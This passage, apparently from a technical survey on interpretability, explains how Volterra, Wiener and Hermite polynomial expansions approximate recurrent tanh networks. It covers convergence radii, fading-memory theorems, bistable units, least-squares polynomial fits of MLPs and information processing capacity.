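$$\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,T\}}\;\prod_{s\in S} x_s x'_s = \prod_{s=1}^{T}\big(1 + x_s x'_s\big).$$

For 100 steps, about 100 multiplications replace a sum of $10^{30}$ terms. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2022), in *Reservoir kernels and Volterra series*, construct a recursive kernel that covers full Volterra series, including repeated inputs and an infinite past. They start from an infinite-dimensional state that is the same for every system with fading memory and an analytic input–output map, so only the linear readout differs between systems. An earlier version of their construction truncated the series at a finite order, which made the recursion impossible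 and the series harder to compute with than the infinite one.

Kernel methods become slow with large datasets, because the sum has one term per training input. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *kVNN*, replace the training inputs with a small set of learned vectors. Each filter in their network computes

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{M_p} \gamma_{p,i}\,(x\cdot w_{p,i})^p,$$

with separate vectors for each order. They use one squared term per filter for images and four for video. A full quadratic polynomial in 50 variables could need 50 squares, so these filters can represent only a small subset of second-order interactions. Stacking them in layers then produces products of higher order.

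The approach seems to work well for networks trained in this form. In a later comparison on UCF-101, Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, report the following:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Volterra network, smaller | 12.4 million | 86.16% |
| Learned powers up to order 2, smaller | 7.7 million | 86.51% |
| Learned powers up to order 3, smaller | 12.2 million | 90.02% |
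| Volterra network, larger | 27.1 million | 90.28% |
| Learned powers up to order 2, larger | 17.8 million | 91.17% |
| Learned powers up to order 3, larger | 29.1 million | 92.67% |

Yun and colleagues say that all the networks share the same backbone and training procedure. However, the Volterra network's two accuracies match, to two decimal places, those that Roheda and Krim published in 2020 for networks with 8.2 and 10.1 million parameters. The comparison may reuse the older results, which would make it less controlled than it appears. Either way, these networks learned their powers during training, so the results don't show whether a few powers would be enough to approximate an existing tanh network.

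### Sparsity

A sparse expansion keeps only the products with large coefficients. The simplest reason to expect sparsity in a recurrent network is that old inputs fade. For one unit with recurrent weight $w$, the linear coefficient at lag $k$ is proportional to $w^k$. Suppose we keep only lags whose linear coefficient is at least 1% of the current input's:

| Recurrent weight | Lags kept, out of 100 | Third-order products among them |
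|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 15,180 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 171,700 |

The reduction in the number of terms is largest for networks with short memories. A network that uses information from 100 steps ago may need many more terms, and the behaviour of such networks is often the hardest to explain by other means.

Small coefficients can also add up. If each of 171,700 dropped terms contributed 0.0001 with the same sign, the total would be about 17, far outside the range of a tanh unit. This is an extreme case, since terms usually have mixed signs, but it shows that dropping only terms with small coefficients doesn't guarantee a small error. The analyst has to compare the shortened sum with the network's output.

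Sparsity and low rank are different assumptions, and a kernel can satisfy one without the other. The square of the sum of 100 inputs has rank 1, but multiplying it out gives 5,050 nonzero products. The sum of the squares of those inputs has only 100 nonzero products, but its rank is 100. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. If each feature of a word is spread over many channels of its embedding, an interaction between two features will look like thousands of small products. The same interaction could be a single term in coordinates that match the features, but choosing those coordinates requires knowing the features.

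### Compact computation and short explanation

Several of these representations are exact and far smaller than the list of coefficients. The table compares the sizes for the third-order part of a network with 512 units, 512 input channels, 100 lags, one output and zero bias. The lifted state also includes the lower orders.

| Representation | Size |
|---|---|
| Tree terms, with a time and unit for each meeting | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ terms |
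| Distinct products of inputs | 2.2 × 10¹³ coefficients |
| Carleman linearization at order three | 22.6 million coordinates |
| Cubes, one per unit and meeting time | 51,200 cubes |
| Original weights | 524,800 numbers |

The weights determine everything above them in the table, but reading them doesn't tell us how the network works. The 51,200 cubes are fewer objects, but each one combines up to 51,200 input variables. So a representation can be small enough to store and run but still too long to understand. In *Implicit Wiener Series for Higher-Order Image Analysis*, Franz and Schölkopf describe the number of terms as an obstacle to both estimation and interpretation, and their kernel method solves the estimation problem.

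Compact computation can still help with explanation because it gives the total of a large group of terms without listing them. For example, with one channel and 100 lags, 5,050 third-order terms contain the input at step 3. To find their combined effect, we can carry $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(3)}$ forward through the sequence, repeat the calculation with $x_3 = 0$, and subtract the new third-order output from the original. Removing inputs in pairs gives the total for any two steps in the same way.

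Such totals might show that most of the interaction comes from a few time steps, and those steps would be a good place to start looking for a circuit. But totals can also hide large terms that cancel, and they don't identify the units where the inputs met. To find those units, we can split the third-order output by meeting unit, which gives 512 numbers for each sequence. If a few units accounted for most of the total on many different sequences, the expansion would give us a short explanation, which we could test by changing those units in the original network.

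## When the series converges and when it fails

Dropping the higher orders of the series is safe only if the remaining orders add up to nearly the network's output. In the two-step example, each extra order brought the sum closer to the true state when both inputs were 0.4, but not when both were 1. We can calculate the input size at which this changes. It depends on the recurrent weight and the sequence length, and it can be very small for a network with a long memory.

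### A single step

The function tanh is smooth and bounded for all real inputs, so it may seem odd that its Taylor series should ever fail. The cause lies in the complex plane. A Taylor series around a point $c$ converges inside the largest disc around $c$ that contains no singularity, meaning a point where the function becomes infinite or otherwise stops being smooth. On the imaginary axis, $\tanh(iy) = i\tan y$, which is infinite at $y = \pm\pi/2$. The logistic sigmoid has its nearest singularities at $\pm i\pi$. The distances from a real operating point $c$ are therefore

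$$R_{\tanh}(c) = \sqrt{c^2 + \pi^2/4}, \qquad R_{\sigma}(c) = \sqrt{c^2 + \pi^2}.$$

At $c = 0$ these radii are 1.57 and 3.14. An input of 2 lies outside the disc for tanh, and the partial sums of the series move further from the true value of 0.964 with each added term: 2, −0.67, 3.60 and −3.31.

The radius of convergence grows as the operating point moves away from zero, but convergence doesn't guarantee that a few terms are enough. Suppose a unit rests at $c = 3$, where tanh is 0.995, and receives a push of −3. The radius is 3.39, so the series converges to the correct value of 0. The sum up to order three is still 0.70, because the push is close to the edge of the disc and the terms therefore shrink slowly.

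### How recurrence shrinks the radius

Take one unit with $u = 1$, zero bias, $h_0 = 0$ and a recurrent weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that no input is larger than $X$ in magnitude. To find out when the series converges, we can replace every term by its absolute value. This turns the series of tanh, $z - z^3/3 + 2z^5/15 - \dots$, into $z + z^3/3 + 2z^5/15 + \dots$, which is the series of tan. The absolute values of all the terms in $h_t$ then add up to at most $H_t$, where

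$$H_t = \tan(w H_{t-1} + X), \qquad H_0 = 0.$$

The series converges as long as the argument of tan stays below $\pi/2$ at every step up to $t$.

This bound is exact for constant inputs. If every input is the imaginary number $iX$, the identity $\tanh(iz) = i\tan z$ makes the state equal to $iH_t$, so the state becomes infinite at the same $X$ as the bound. With a constant input, the series is a power series in one variable, which diverges at every point farther from the expansion point than the nearest singularity. It therefore also diverges for real constant inputs larger than this $X$, although the network's state stays finite there.

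For sequences of any length, $H_t$ has to settle at a finite value, so the equation $h = \tan(wh + X)$ needs a solution. Let $y = wh + X$. Then $h = \tan y$ and

$$X = y - w\tan y.$$

The right-hand side is largest where $\cos^2 y = w$, which gives

$$X_{\max} = \arccos\sqrt{w} - \sqrt{w(1-w)}.$$

| Steps | Radius for $w = 0.5$ | Radius for $w = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
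| 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Any number | 0.285 | 0.022 |

The radius of 0.92 in the second row explains the two-step example, since inputs of 0.4 lie inside it and inputs of 1 lie outside. Near a singularity of this kind, each extra odd order reduces the error by a factor of roughly $(0.92/0.4)^2 \approx 5.3$, which agrees with the factor of about five found earlier. But if the input were 0.4 at every step, the series would converge for only the first seven steps.

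When $w$ is close to 1, the radius of convergence for long sequences is approximately $\tfrac23(1-w)^{3/2}$. The network's memory lasts about $1/(1-w)$ steps, so making it ten times as long reduces the radius by a factor of about 32. At $w = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.0007.

Saturation does not explain the failure here, although small inputs can build up to a large state. With $w = 0.9$ and a constant input of 0.03, slightly above the limit of 0.022, the state settles at 0.2475. The argument of tanh is then about 0.25, where tanh is almost linear. The sums up to orders one, three, five and seven nevertheless settle at 0.300, 0.210, 0.286 and 0.200.

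Local truncation at degree three avoids this difficulty and gives 0.2466, an error of less than half a percent. The problem comes from reordering the result by powers of the input. In a network with a long memory, the state returns to zero slowly, so even a small cubic correction, fed back many times, changes the final state substantially. The global series needs ever higher orders to represent that change, and local truncation includes those orders automatically.

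The radius describes a worst case, in which all inputs push in the same direction. With $w = 0.5$ and the two inputs $X$ and $-X$, the series by order converges for input sizes up to about 1.40 instead of 0.92, because terms of the same order partly cancel. A low-order approximation may therefore stay accurate for inputs that fluctuate around zero, even at sizes where a constant input would make the series diverge.

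For a network with many units, the same argument gives a sufficient condition if we replace $w$ with the largest row sum of absolute values in $W$ and multiply $X$ by the largest such sum in $U$. If the sum for $W$ is at least 1, the condition gives no positive radius for sequences of unlimited length. For 512 units with random weights of variance $g^2/512$, a typical row sum is about $18g$, so the condition gives a positive radius only for $g$ below about 0.055, although the linearized network is stable up to about $g = 1$. The condition is too strict for most networks, and their true radius is unknown unless someone computes it.

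### Bounds on the remaining terms

Boyd and colleagues put this kind of calculation into a general form. For each kernel, they add up the absolute values of its coefficients to get a norm $\|g_n\|$, and they define the gain bound function

$$f(x) = \sum_{n\ge1} \|g_n\|\,x^n.$$

The Volterra series converges for all inputs smaller than the radius of convergence of $f$. An input of size at most $x$ produces an output of size at most $f(x)$, excluding the constant term. The sum of the terms of $f(x)$ above order $N$ bounds the error from truncating the series at order $N$.

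For the one-unit network, $H_t$ is the gain bound function with $x = X$. In the two-step example, $H_2 = 0.7010$ at an input size of 0.4. The first-order part accounts for 0.6 and the third-order part for 0.0827, so truncating the series after third order leaves an error of at most 0.0183. The actual error was 0.0125. Outside the radius, the bound is infinite.

They also bound the radius for one system that feeds another. If the first system is $B$ and the second is $A$, the radius of the combination satisfies

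$$\rho_{AB} \ge \min\{\rho_B,\; f_B^{-1}(\rho_A)\}.$$

The input must be small enough for $B$'s series to converge and for $B$'s largest possible output to stay within $A$'s radius of convergence. *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* obtains the same inequality for its response functions. In an unrolled network, every step feeds the next, so the second condition becomes stricter as the sequence gets longer. Thitsa and Gray (2012), in *On the Radius of Convergence of Interconnected Analytic Nonlinear Input-Output Systems*, extend the analysis to systems connected in series, in parallel, and in feedback loops.

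*Computation of convergence radius and error bounds of Volterra series* (Hélie and Laroche, 2010) gives computable bounds that aren't limited to short times, which matters for long sequences. The bounds cover systems with several inputs, where the dynamics may depend on the state through any analytic function but on the inputs only linearly. A tanh recurrence has its input inside the nonlinearity, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

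### Fading memory and polynomial approximation

The best-known theorem about Volterra series concerns approximation, and it holds for far larger inputs than the radii above. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, start from a precise definition of fading memory. Choose weights $a_k$ between 0 and 1 that decrease to zero as the lag $k$ grows. A system has fading memory on a set of inputs if, for every input $u$ in the set and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that for every other input $v$ in the set

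$$\sup_{k\ge0}\; a_k\,|u_{t-k} - v_{t-k}| < \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |y_t(u) - y_t(v)| < \varepsilon.$$

Two inputs may differ greatly in the distant past, where the weights are small, and still have to produce nearly the same output now.

In discrete time, the theorem covers all input sequences that never exceed a bound $M$. If a time-invariant system has fading memory on this set, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some finite Volterra series stays within $\varepsilon$ of the system's output for every input in the set and at every time step. This series can be a polynomial in a finite number of recent inputs. In continuous time, the inputs must also have a limited rate of change. Earlier theorems covered only finite stretches of time, and *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) calls the extension to infinite time a major breakthrough.

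The theorem relies on a generalization of Weierstrass's theorem, by which polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as we like. This doesn't guarantee that the system's Taylor series converges. For example, the absolute value $|x|$ is continuous but has no derivative at zero, and hence no Taylor series there. Boyd and Chua give a system of this kind, a detector that computes a running root mean square. It has fading memory, so the theorem applies, but no Volterra series represents it exactly because a constant input $\alpha$ produces the output $|\alpha|$.

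Between −2 and 2, the polynomial $0.855x - 0.093x^3$ stays within 0.065 of tanh, while the Taylor polynomial of the same degree, $x - x^3/3$, is off by 1.63 at the ends. The coefficients of the better polynomial are chosen to fit the interval rather than computed from derivatives at the operating point.

Grigoryeva and Ortega show that a recurrent network has fading memory for all bounded inputs if its update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. A one-unit tanh network is a contraction whenever $|w| < 1$. With $w = 0.9$, finite Volterra series can therefore approximate the network for inputs up to 10 or any other bound, although the series around zero fails for constant inputs above 0.022.

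A polynomial from the theorem may not be a useful circuit. The theorem assumes nothing about the inside of the system, so a coefficient in the approximation need not correspond to any set of paths through the hidden units. It also gives no practical limit on the number of terms. Boyd and Chua say that finding an approximation of reasonable size is harder, and that they know of no general procedure for doing so from input–output measurements alone. Grigoryeva and Ortega add that, for bounded inputs, the fading memory property doesn't determine how fast the memory fades, so it doesn't show how many past inputs the polynomial will need.

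Boyd and Chua also prove that the approximating series can be a stable linear system followed by a polynomial readout. *Kernel Modelling of Fading Memory Systems* (2024) describes the linear part as a bank of filters, large enough to give every input signal in the set a different state. Inputs then interact only in the readout, whereas in a tanh network they interact at every step. The approximation can therefore reproduce the network's behaviour while computing it quite differently.

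### Two stable states

Fading memory is a strong assumption for a network whose purpose is to remember something. In *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985), Boyd and Chua conclude that a very wide class of circuits has fading memory, but that circuits with "truly nonlinear behavior" do not. The simplest example of a circuit without fading memory is a unit that stores one bit.

Without input, the recurrence $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ has three fixed points, 0 and approximately ±0.9575. The slope of the update at zero is 2, so nearby states move away from it. At the other two points the slope is $2(1 - 0.9575^2) = 0.166$, so small deviations die out within a few steps. The unit can therefore stay in either outer state indefinitely, and which one it is in depends on its past.

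Suppose the unit rests at +0.9575. A single input of −0.1 lowers the state to 0.9483. The local series to second order gives 0.9484, and both return to the resting state soon afterwards. The series is very accurate for inputs of this size.

A single input of −2 moves the state to $\tanh(1.915 - 2) = -0.085$, just below zero, and the following steps take it down to −0.9575. The third-order local series instead gives +0.084 after the pulse and then returns to +0.9575. Every order obeys a linear recurrence with the factor 0.166, so its contribution dies out once the input stops, and a series with any finite number of orders returns to the starting state.

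The radius of convergence reveals the switch. For a single pulse, we can locate the singularities of the later states by working backwards from those of tanh:

| Steps, counting the pulse | Radius of the local series |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.92 |
| Limit | 1.915 |

The limit is exactly the pulse size that takes the state to zero, the balance point between the two stable states. A smaller input can switch the unit if it is sustained. The upper fixed point disappears once the input falls below about −0.533, so the local series for a long constant input cannot have a radius of convergence greater than about 0.533.

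Grigoryeva and Ortega analyse a similar unit with $\sigma(x) = x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$ in place of tanh. If the recurrent weight $a$ is greater than 1, the nonzero fixed points are $\pm\sqrt{a^2-1}/a$, and the slope there is $1/a^2$. For $a = 2$, the fixed points are ±0.866 and the slope is 0.25. They cite H. Jaeger's result that no single fading-memory description covers all inputs, because the input history does not always determine the state. They prove that, for sufficiently small inputs, there is a well-defined system with fading memory around each of the two stable states. A network with several stable states may therefore need a separate series for each, and an account of how inputs move it between them.

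Better coefficients cannot remove this limitation. Boyd and colleagues prove that if two inputs lie within the radius of convergence and eventually agree, the outputs of the series also eventually agree. A stored bit violates this because a pulse from long ago still determines the output. Boyd and Chua make a similar argument about a device that holds the highest input it has ever received. A pulse of height 1 permanently changes the device's output from 0 to 1, while the output of any finite Volterra series returns to the constant it started from, so the error must be at least 0.5 at some time. For the bistable unit, whose outputs differ by 1.915, the error must be at least 0.9575.

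### Line attractors, oscillations and chaos

The sentiment classifiers described earlier store evidence on a line attractor, a line of marginally stable points that holds a continuous quantity instead of a bit. The Jacobian has an eigenvalue close to 1 along that line. In the one-unit formula, the radius of convergence for unlimited sequences goes to zero as $w$ approaches 1, but for a sequence of 100 steps at $w = 1$ it is still about 0.002.

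A line attractor can be less of a problem than one would expect from this number. The linear integrator $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$ retains every input indefinitely, so it lacks fading memory, but a single path per input describes it exactly. The difficulty comes from nonlinearity along the direction in which the network stores information. If a trained network moves almost linearly along its line and is nonlinear mainly in directions that decay quickly, low orders may still work well for sequences of moderate length. The sentiment classifiers are natural candidates, but the accuracy of low orders for them has to be measured.

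A Volterra series with a constant input settles to a constant output, so it also cannot represent an oscillation that the network sustains by itself. Boyd and colleagues prove that the output of a convergent series settles into a pattern that repeats with the period of its input. Such a series therefore cannot represent a counter that switches its output between 0 and 1 at every pulse, because if a pulse arrives every 10 steps, the counter's output repeats every 20.

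In a chaotic network, small differences between states grow until they are as large as the states themselves. If the effect of a small change in one input grows by 10% per step, it is about 13,800 times as large after 100 steps. A tanh unit can change by at most 2, so the linear prediction must be wrong for any input change that would directly move the unit by more than about 0.00015. Higher-order terms have to cancel almost all of the linear growth, and the range of input changes for which a few of these terms suffice shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

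### A fixed start and a finite sequence

The Taylor series can still converge in these counterexamples if the input sequence is finite. In practice, sequences are finite, and a network normally starts each one from the same state. The hidden state after $T$ steps is then a finite composition of analytic functions, so it is an analytic function of the $T$ inputs, even if the network is bistable, oscillating or chaotic. Its Taylor series around any real-valued input sequence therefore converges for small enough changes to the inputs. Boyd and Chua note that Volterra series have a finite-time version, in which the input is zero before the start, and that this version can cover unstable systems.

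The reply shows that the series exists, but not that it is useful. For the bistable unit that starts at +0.9575, the series for a pulse of −2 converges after two steps, since the radius of convergence is 2.03. But the pulse is so close to that radius that each term is only about 1.4% smaller than the one before, and an accurate sum would need hundreds of orders. After three steps, the series for the same pulse diverges.

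We could also expand around the sequence that contains the pulse. The resulting series correctly ends near −0.9575, but in the long run it converges only for changes to the pulse smaller than 0.085, because a larger change can prevent the switch. Its coefficients describe behavior close to that one sequence, and they vary with the time step because the state is moving.

The polynomial recurrence $h_t = \tfrac32 h_{t-1} - \tfrac12 h_{t-1}^3 + x_t$ has stable states at +1 and −1 and can store a bit as long as its inputs stay moderate. Unrolled over many steps, it becomes a polynomial of very high degree in the inputs, and truncating that polynomial at a fixed order would destroy the memory. For networks that store information this way, a low-order approximation of the update may therefore work even though a low-order series in the inputs cannot. The approximation would have to be accurate over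 the whole range of states that the network visits, and a Taylor polynomial at a single operating point rarely is.

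## Fitting low-order polynomials to typical inputs

We can choose a distribution of inputs and find the polynomial with the smallest average squared error over it, rather than taking coefficients from derivatives at one operating point. The fitted coefficients depend on the input distribution as well as the weights, which makes them harder to interpret as parts of a circuit.

### One tanh unit with Gaussian input

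Suppose that the number $z$ inside a tanh follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The line $az$ with the least mean squared error has slope

$$a = \frac{E[z\tanh z]}{E[z^2]} \approx 0.606,$$

where $E$ denotes the average over the distribution. The tangent at zero has slope 1, but about a third of the inputs are larger than 1 in magnitude, where tanh has already flattened. The variance of $\tanh z$ is 0.394, and the best line captures 93% of it.

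| Approximation | Mean squared error | As a share of the variance of $\tanh z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ (Taylor, degree 1) | 0.183 | 46% |
| $0.606z$ (best line) | 0.027 | 7% |
| $z - z^3/3$ (Taylor, degree 3) | 0.819 | 208% |
| $0.788z - 0.061z^3$ (best cubic) | 0.005 | 1.4% |

An approximation that always returned zero would have an error of 100%, so the Taylor cubic is worse than nothing on these inputs.

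The linear coefficient of the best polynomial changes from 0.606 to 0.788 when we allow a cubic term, because $z$ and $z^3$ are correlated. Hermite polynomials remove this correlation. The first four are

$$He_0 = 1, \quad He_1 = z, \quad He_2 = z^2 - 1, \quad He_3 = z^3 - 3z,$$

and the average of $He_m He_n$ over the standard normal is zero unless $m = n$, when it is $n!$. Writing $f(z) = \sum_n c_n He_n(z)$ gives

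$$c_n = \frac{E[f(z)\,He_n(z)]}{n!} = \frac{E[f^{(n)}(z)]}{n!}.$$

The second equality holds for smooth functions that don't grow too fast, and its $n=1$ case is Stein's lemma. The Taylor coefficient is the $n$-th derivative at a point, divided by $n!$, while the Hermite coefficient uses the average of that derivative over the inputs. Adding a term to the Hermite expansion never changes the earlier ones. For tanh, the terms of degree 1, 3 and 5 account for 93.0%, 5.6% and 1.0% of the variance.

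### The Wiener series and cross-correlation

The Wiener series, the orthogonal version of the Volterra series, extends this to sequences. It assumes that the input is white Gaussian noise, so inputs at different steps are independent draws from a normal distribution. Its terms are products of Hermite polynomials of inputs at different steps. At order three and variance 1, for example, they include $He_3(x_t)$, $He_2(x_t)\,x_{t-1}$ and $x_t\,x_{t-1}\,x_{t-2}$.

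For a finite sequence, this series converges in mean square whenever the output has finite variance. It is not limited by a radius of convergence, so it applies even to the bistable unit of the previous section. However, the first few orders may still capture little of the output.

In 1965, Y. W. Lee and Martin Schetzen published a way to measure the coefficients without access to the weights. Drive the system with white Gaussian noise of variance $P$ and record the output $y_t$. The average output is the constant term, $k_0$. The first-order coefficient for lag $\tau$ is the correlation between the output and the input $\tau$ steps earlier:

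$$k_1(\tau) = \frac{1}{P}\,E[y_t\,x_{t-\tau}].$$

Next, subtract the constant and linear parts from the output and correlate the remainder with products of two past inputs. Then subtract the second-order part and correlate with products of three. In general,

$$k_n(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) = \frac{1}{n!\,P^n}\,E\big[\big(y_t - G_0 - \dots - G_{n-1}\big)\,x_{t-\tau_1}\cdots x_{t-\tau_n}\big],$$

where $G_m$ is the complete term of order $m$. The subtraction matters when lags coincide. A square $x_{t-\tau}^2$ has mean $P$, so a constant output would otherwise produce a second-order coefficient. The second-order term needs the same correction and is

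$$G_2 = \sum_{\tau_1,\tau_2} k_2(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,x_{t-\tau_1}x_{t-\tau_2} - P\sum_\tau k_2(\tau,\tau).$$

Applying the first-order formula to the two-step network $h_2 = \tanh(0.5\tanh(x_1) + x_2)$ with $P = 1$ gives coefficients of about 0.588 for $x_2$ and 0.180 for $x_1$. Both are smaller than the Volterra coefficients, which are 1 and 0.5. The $x_1$ coefficient shrinks proportionally more because $x_1$ passes through two tanh functions, so the fitted linear part has a shorter memory under strong inputs.

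The main practical difficulty is sampling noise. With 10,000 samples, chance correlations make each coefficient appear to explain roughly a ten-thousandth of the output's variance. This is harmless for the 100 linear coefficients of a network with one input channel and 100 lags. For its 171,700 third-order products, however, these spurious contributions add up to about 17 times the output's variance. Fitting the third-order terms therefore requires far more data or an assumption such as sparsity or low rank.

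### The same weights with different coefficients

Fitted coefficients change with the input distribution because different inputs reach different parts of the tanh curve. For a normal input with mean zero:

| Standard deviation of input | Best linear gain | Variance captured by the line | Cubic coefficient of the best cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.000 | 100% | −0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.826 | 98.4% | −0.166 |
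| 1 | 0.606 | 93.0% | −0.061 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 83.8% | −0.013 |

The first row gives the Taylor coefficients. By the last row, the cubic coefficient has almost vanished, although the response is much more nonlinear.

A fitted polynomial describes the network together with its inputs, so any claim about a circuit that is based on it should specify the input distribution. By Stein's lemma, the gain of 0.606 equals the average effect of a small change in the input, so it correctly predicts the mean result of many small interventions. It is wrong for most of them individually, because the slope is 1 at $z = 0$ and 0.07 at $z = 2$. Taylor coefficients also depend on the operating point, but they don't change when the data do.

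With non-Gaussian inputs, the order of an effect can be ambiguous. Suppose that $z$ is 2 with probability one third and −1 otherwise. Then the quadratic function $z^2$ takes the values 4 and 1, exactly matching the line $z + 2$. Each coordinate of a one-hot symbol also takes only two values, so its square adds nothing that a linear term and a constant cannot express. Products of different coordinates can still describe interactions.

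### Polynomial versions of trained feedforward networks

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) apply least-squares fitting to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no recurrence. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, or a mixture of Gaussians, with means and covariances that match the data. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, the inputs to the activation function $\phi$ are then Gaussian too. The best linear approximation depends on $f$ only through the mean of $f(x)$ and its covariance with $x$, and both reduce to one-dimensional integrals. These integrals have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU, and can be computed numerically for other activations such as tanh.

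The quadratic approximation adds every product $x_ix_j$ as an extra input and again fits a linear function. The method extends to any degree and to gated layers. The printed formula for two factors mistakenly multiplies a product of intercepts by a covariance; according to the derivation, the two should be added.

The experiment used a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. At the end of training, quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The error of the linear approximation began to rise sharply between training steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic error hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns mostly quadratic features.

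The quadratic fit was only partly in closed form, because the covariance matrix of the 307,720 products of pixels would have about 95 billion entries. The coefficients were first computed for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, then adjusted by gradient descent on samples from a Gaussian mixture imitating the digits. The comparison over training also used samples from this mixture.

The shape of ReLU also makes it easy to fit with a quadratic. For a standard normal input, a line captures 73% of the variance of a single ReLU with its threshold at zero, and a quadratic captures 97%. So some of the high score may reflect the activation function and the Gaussian inputs more than anything the network learned.

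Belrose and Rigg found stronger evidence that the coefficients matter by removing the linear approximation's ten input directions from the test images. Removing four reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to nearly chance, although people could still read the digits. The fitted coefficients thus identified directions the network depended on, though the experiment did not test any single coefficient or quadratic interaction.

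Analysts can also check an approximation input by input. In *Agnostic eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Method Based on Volterra Series*, Contreras and Bocklitz train three second-order Volterra layers to copy a classifier's outputs. They use the resulting map of important input elements only where the Volterra output is close to the classifier's. Such agreement is a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't show that the two networks combine their inputs the same way.

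### When the approximation supplies its own state

A feedforward approximation receives the same inputs as the original network. In a recurrence, each step also takes the previous state as input, and an approximation running on its own computes that state itself. If its states drift from the distribution used for fitting, the fitted coefficients are no longer the best ones. The rollout error can therefore be large even when the one-step error is tiny.

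The bistable unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ shows how this happens. Let the inputs be independent normal draws with standard deviation 0.1, and collect equal numbers of steps near the two stable states, ±0.9575. The best linear update is approximately

$$h_t \approx 0.99993\,h_{t-1} + 0.085\,x_t.$$

The fit explains 99.99% of the variance when given the true previous state, with a typical error of 0.007. But nearly all of that variance comes from the difference between the two stable states, so the fit captures that a positive state stays positive but not the pull toward each stable state, which shrinks a small deviation to about a sixth of its size at every step.

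In a rollout, the approximation's deviations accumulate. The typical error reaches about 0.08 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the approximation has the wrong sign about a fifth of the time, while the original unit almost never switches sign. A cubic update could represent the two states and the pull towards them, but even one with a high one-step score might not, because the fit would have to weight small deviations heavily enough. A cubic can also diverge if the rollout leaves the fitted range.

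One response is to run the approximation, collect the states it visits, and refit it using the original network's updates from those states. Refitting changes the states again, so this procedure may not converge. Another response is to fit the output directly as a polynomial in the inputs, as the Wiener series does. The distribution of the inputs doesn't depend on the approximation, so errors cannot feed back, but the polynomial may need many lags and high orders.

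### Information processing capacity

Information processing capacity measures how a network's response is divided among polynomials of past inputs. It comes from reservoir computing, which usually keeps random recurrent weights fixed and trains only a linear readout. In the version set out by Benavoli, Binder and Chen (2026), in *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels*, the network receives independent random inputs, and the analyst tries to reconstruct a chosen polynomial $b$ of those inputs from its current state. With the states centred at zero, the capacity for $b$ is

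$$C(b) = 1 - \min_{q}\frac{E[(b - q\cdot h)^2]}{E[b^2]}.$$

The capacity for a target $b$ is 1 if some weighted sum of hidden units equals $b$ exactly, and 0 if no weighted sum helps to approximate it. The polynomials must be orthogonal so that the same ability is not counted twice. For uniform inputs between −1 and 1, the usual choice is products of Legendre polynomials, such as $u$ and $(3u^2-1)/2$, at different lags. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) notes that Gaussian inputs require Hermite polynomials instead, and that trigonometric functions also work.

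The capacities for all such polynomials sum to at most the number of state variables. Benavoli and colleagues credit this bound to Dambre and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2012. The sum reaches the bound if the network has fading memory and no unit is a linear combination of the others. A single tanh unit with standard normal input and no recurrence has a total capacity of 1, divided among the degrees in the same proportions as its variance. In *A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems* (2019), Kubota, Takahashi and Nakajima prove a general link between capacities and the coefficients of an expansion in orthogonal polynomials. They also extend the measure to systems whose response changes over time.

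With several units, capacity and variance can differ greatly. Suppose one unit holds $x$ and another holds $x + 0.01\,He_3(x)$, with $x$ standard normal. A readout can recover $He_3(x)$ perfectly by subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 100. The linear and cubic capacities are both 1, although the cubic part makes up only 0.03% of the two units' combined variance. A network with a large nonlinear capacity may therefore still have a good linear approximation for a particular output.

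*A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory* (Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues, 2023) measured the capacity of a random tanh network with 50 units while varying the feedback gain, which scales the recurrent weights, and the input gain, which scales the input weights. When the feedback gain was below 1, the total capacity stayed close to 50 at every input gain. Above 1, it fell when the inputs were weak.

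The total capacity changed much less than its distribution across polynomial degrees. At low input gain the capacity was mainly linear, and raising the input gain shifted it to higher degrees. Only odd degrees appeared, as in the Volterra series at zero bias. Stronger nonlinearity came with shorter memory. At low input gain, the longest delay the network could represent rose steeply with the feedback gain until that gain reached 1.13.

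These profiles had some connection to performance. With the feedback gain at 0.9, a higher input gain improved accuracy on exclusive-or, a task that asks whether two binary inputs differ. Accuracy on a nested version of this task rose with the highest degree the network could represent. The longest measured delay was a less reliable guide, because it exceeded the longest delay at which the network could still identify which of ten inputs had been active.

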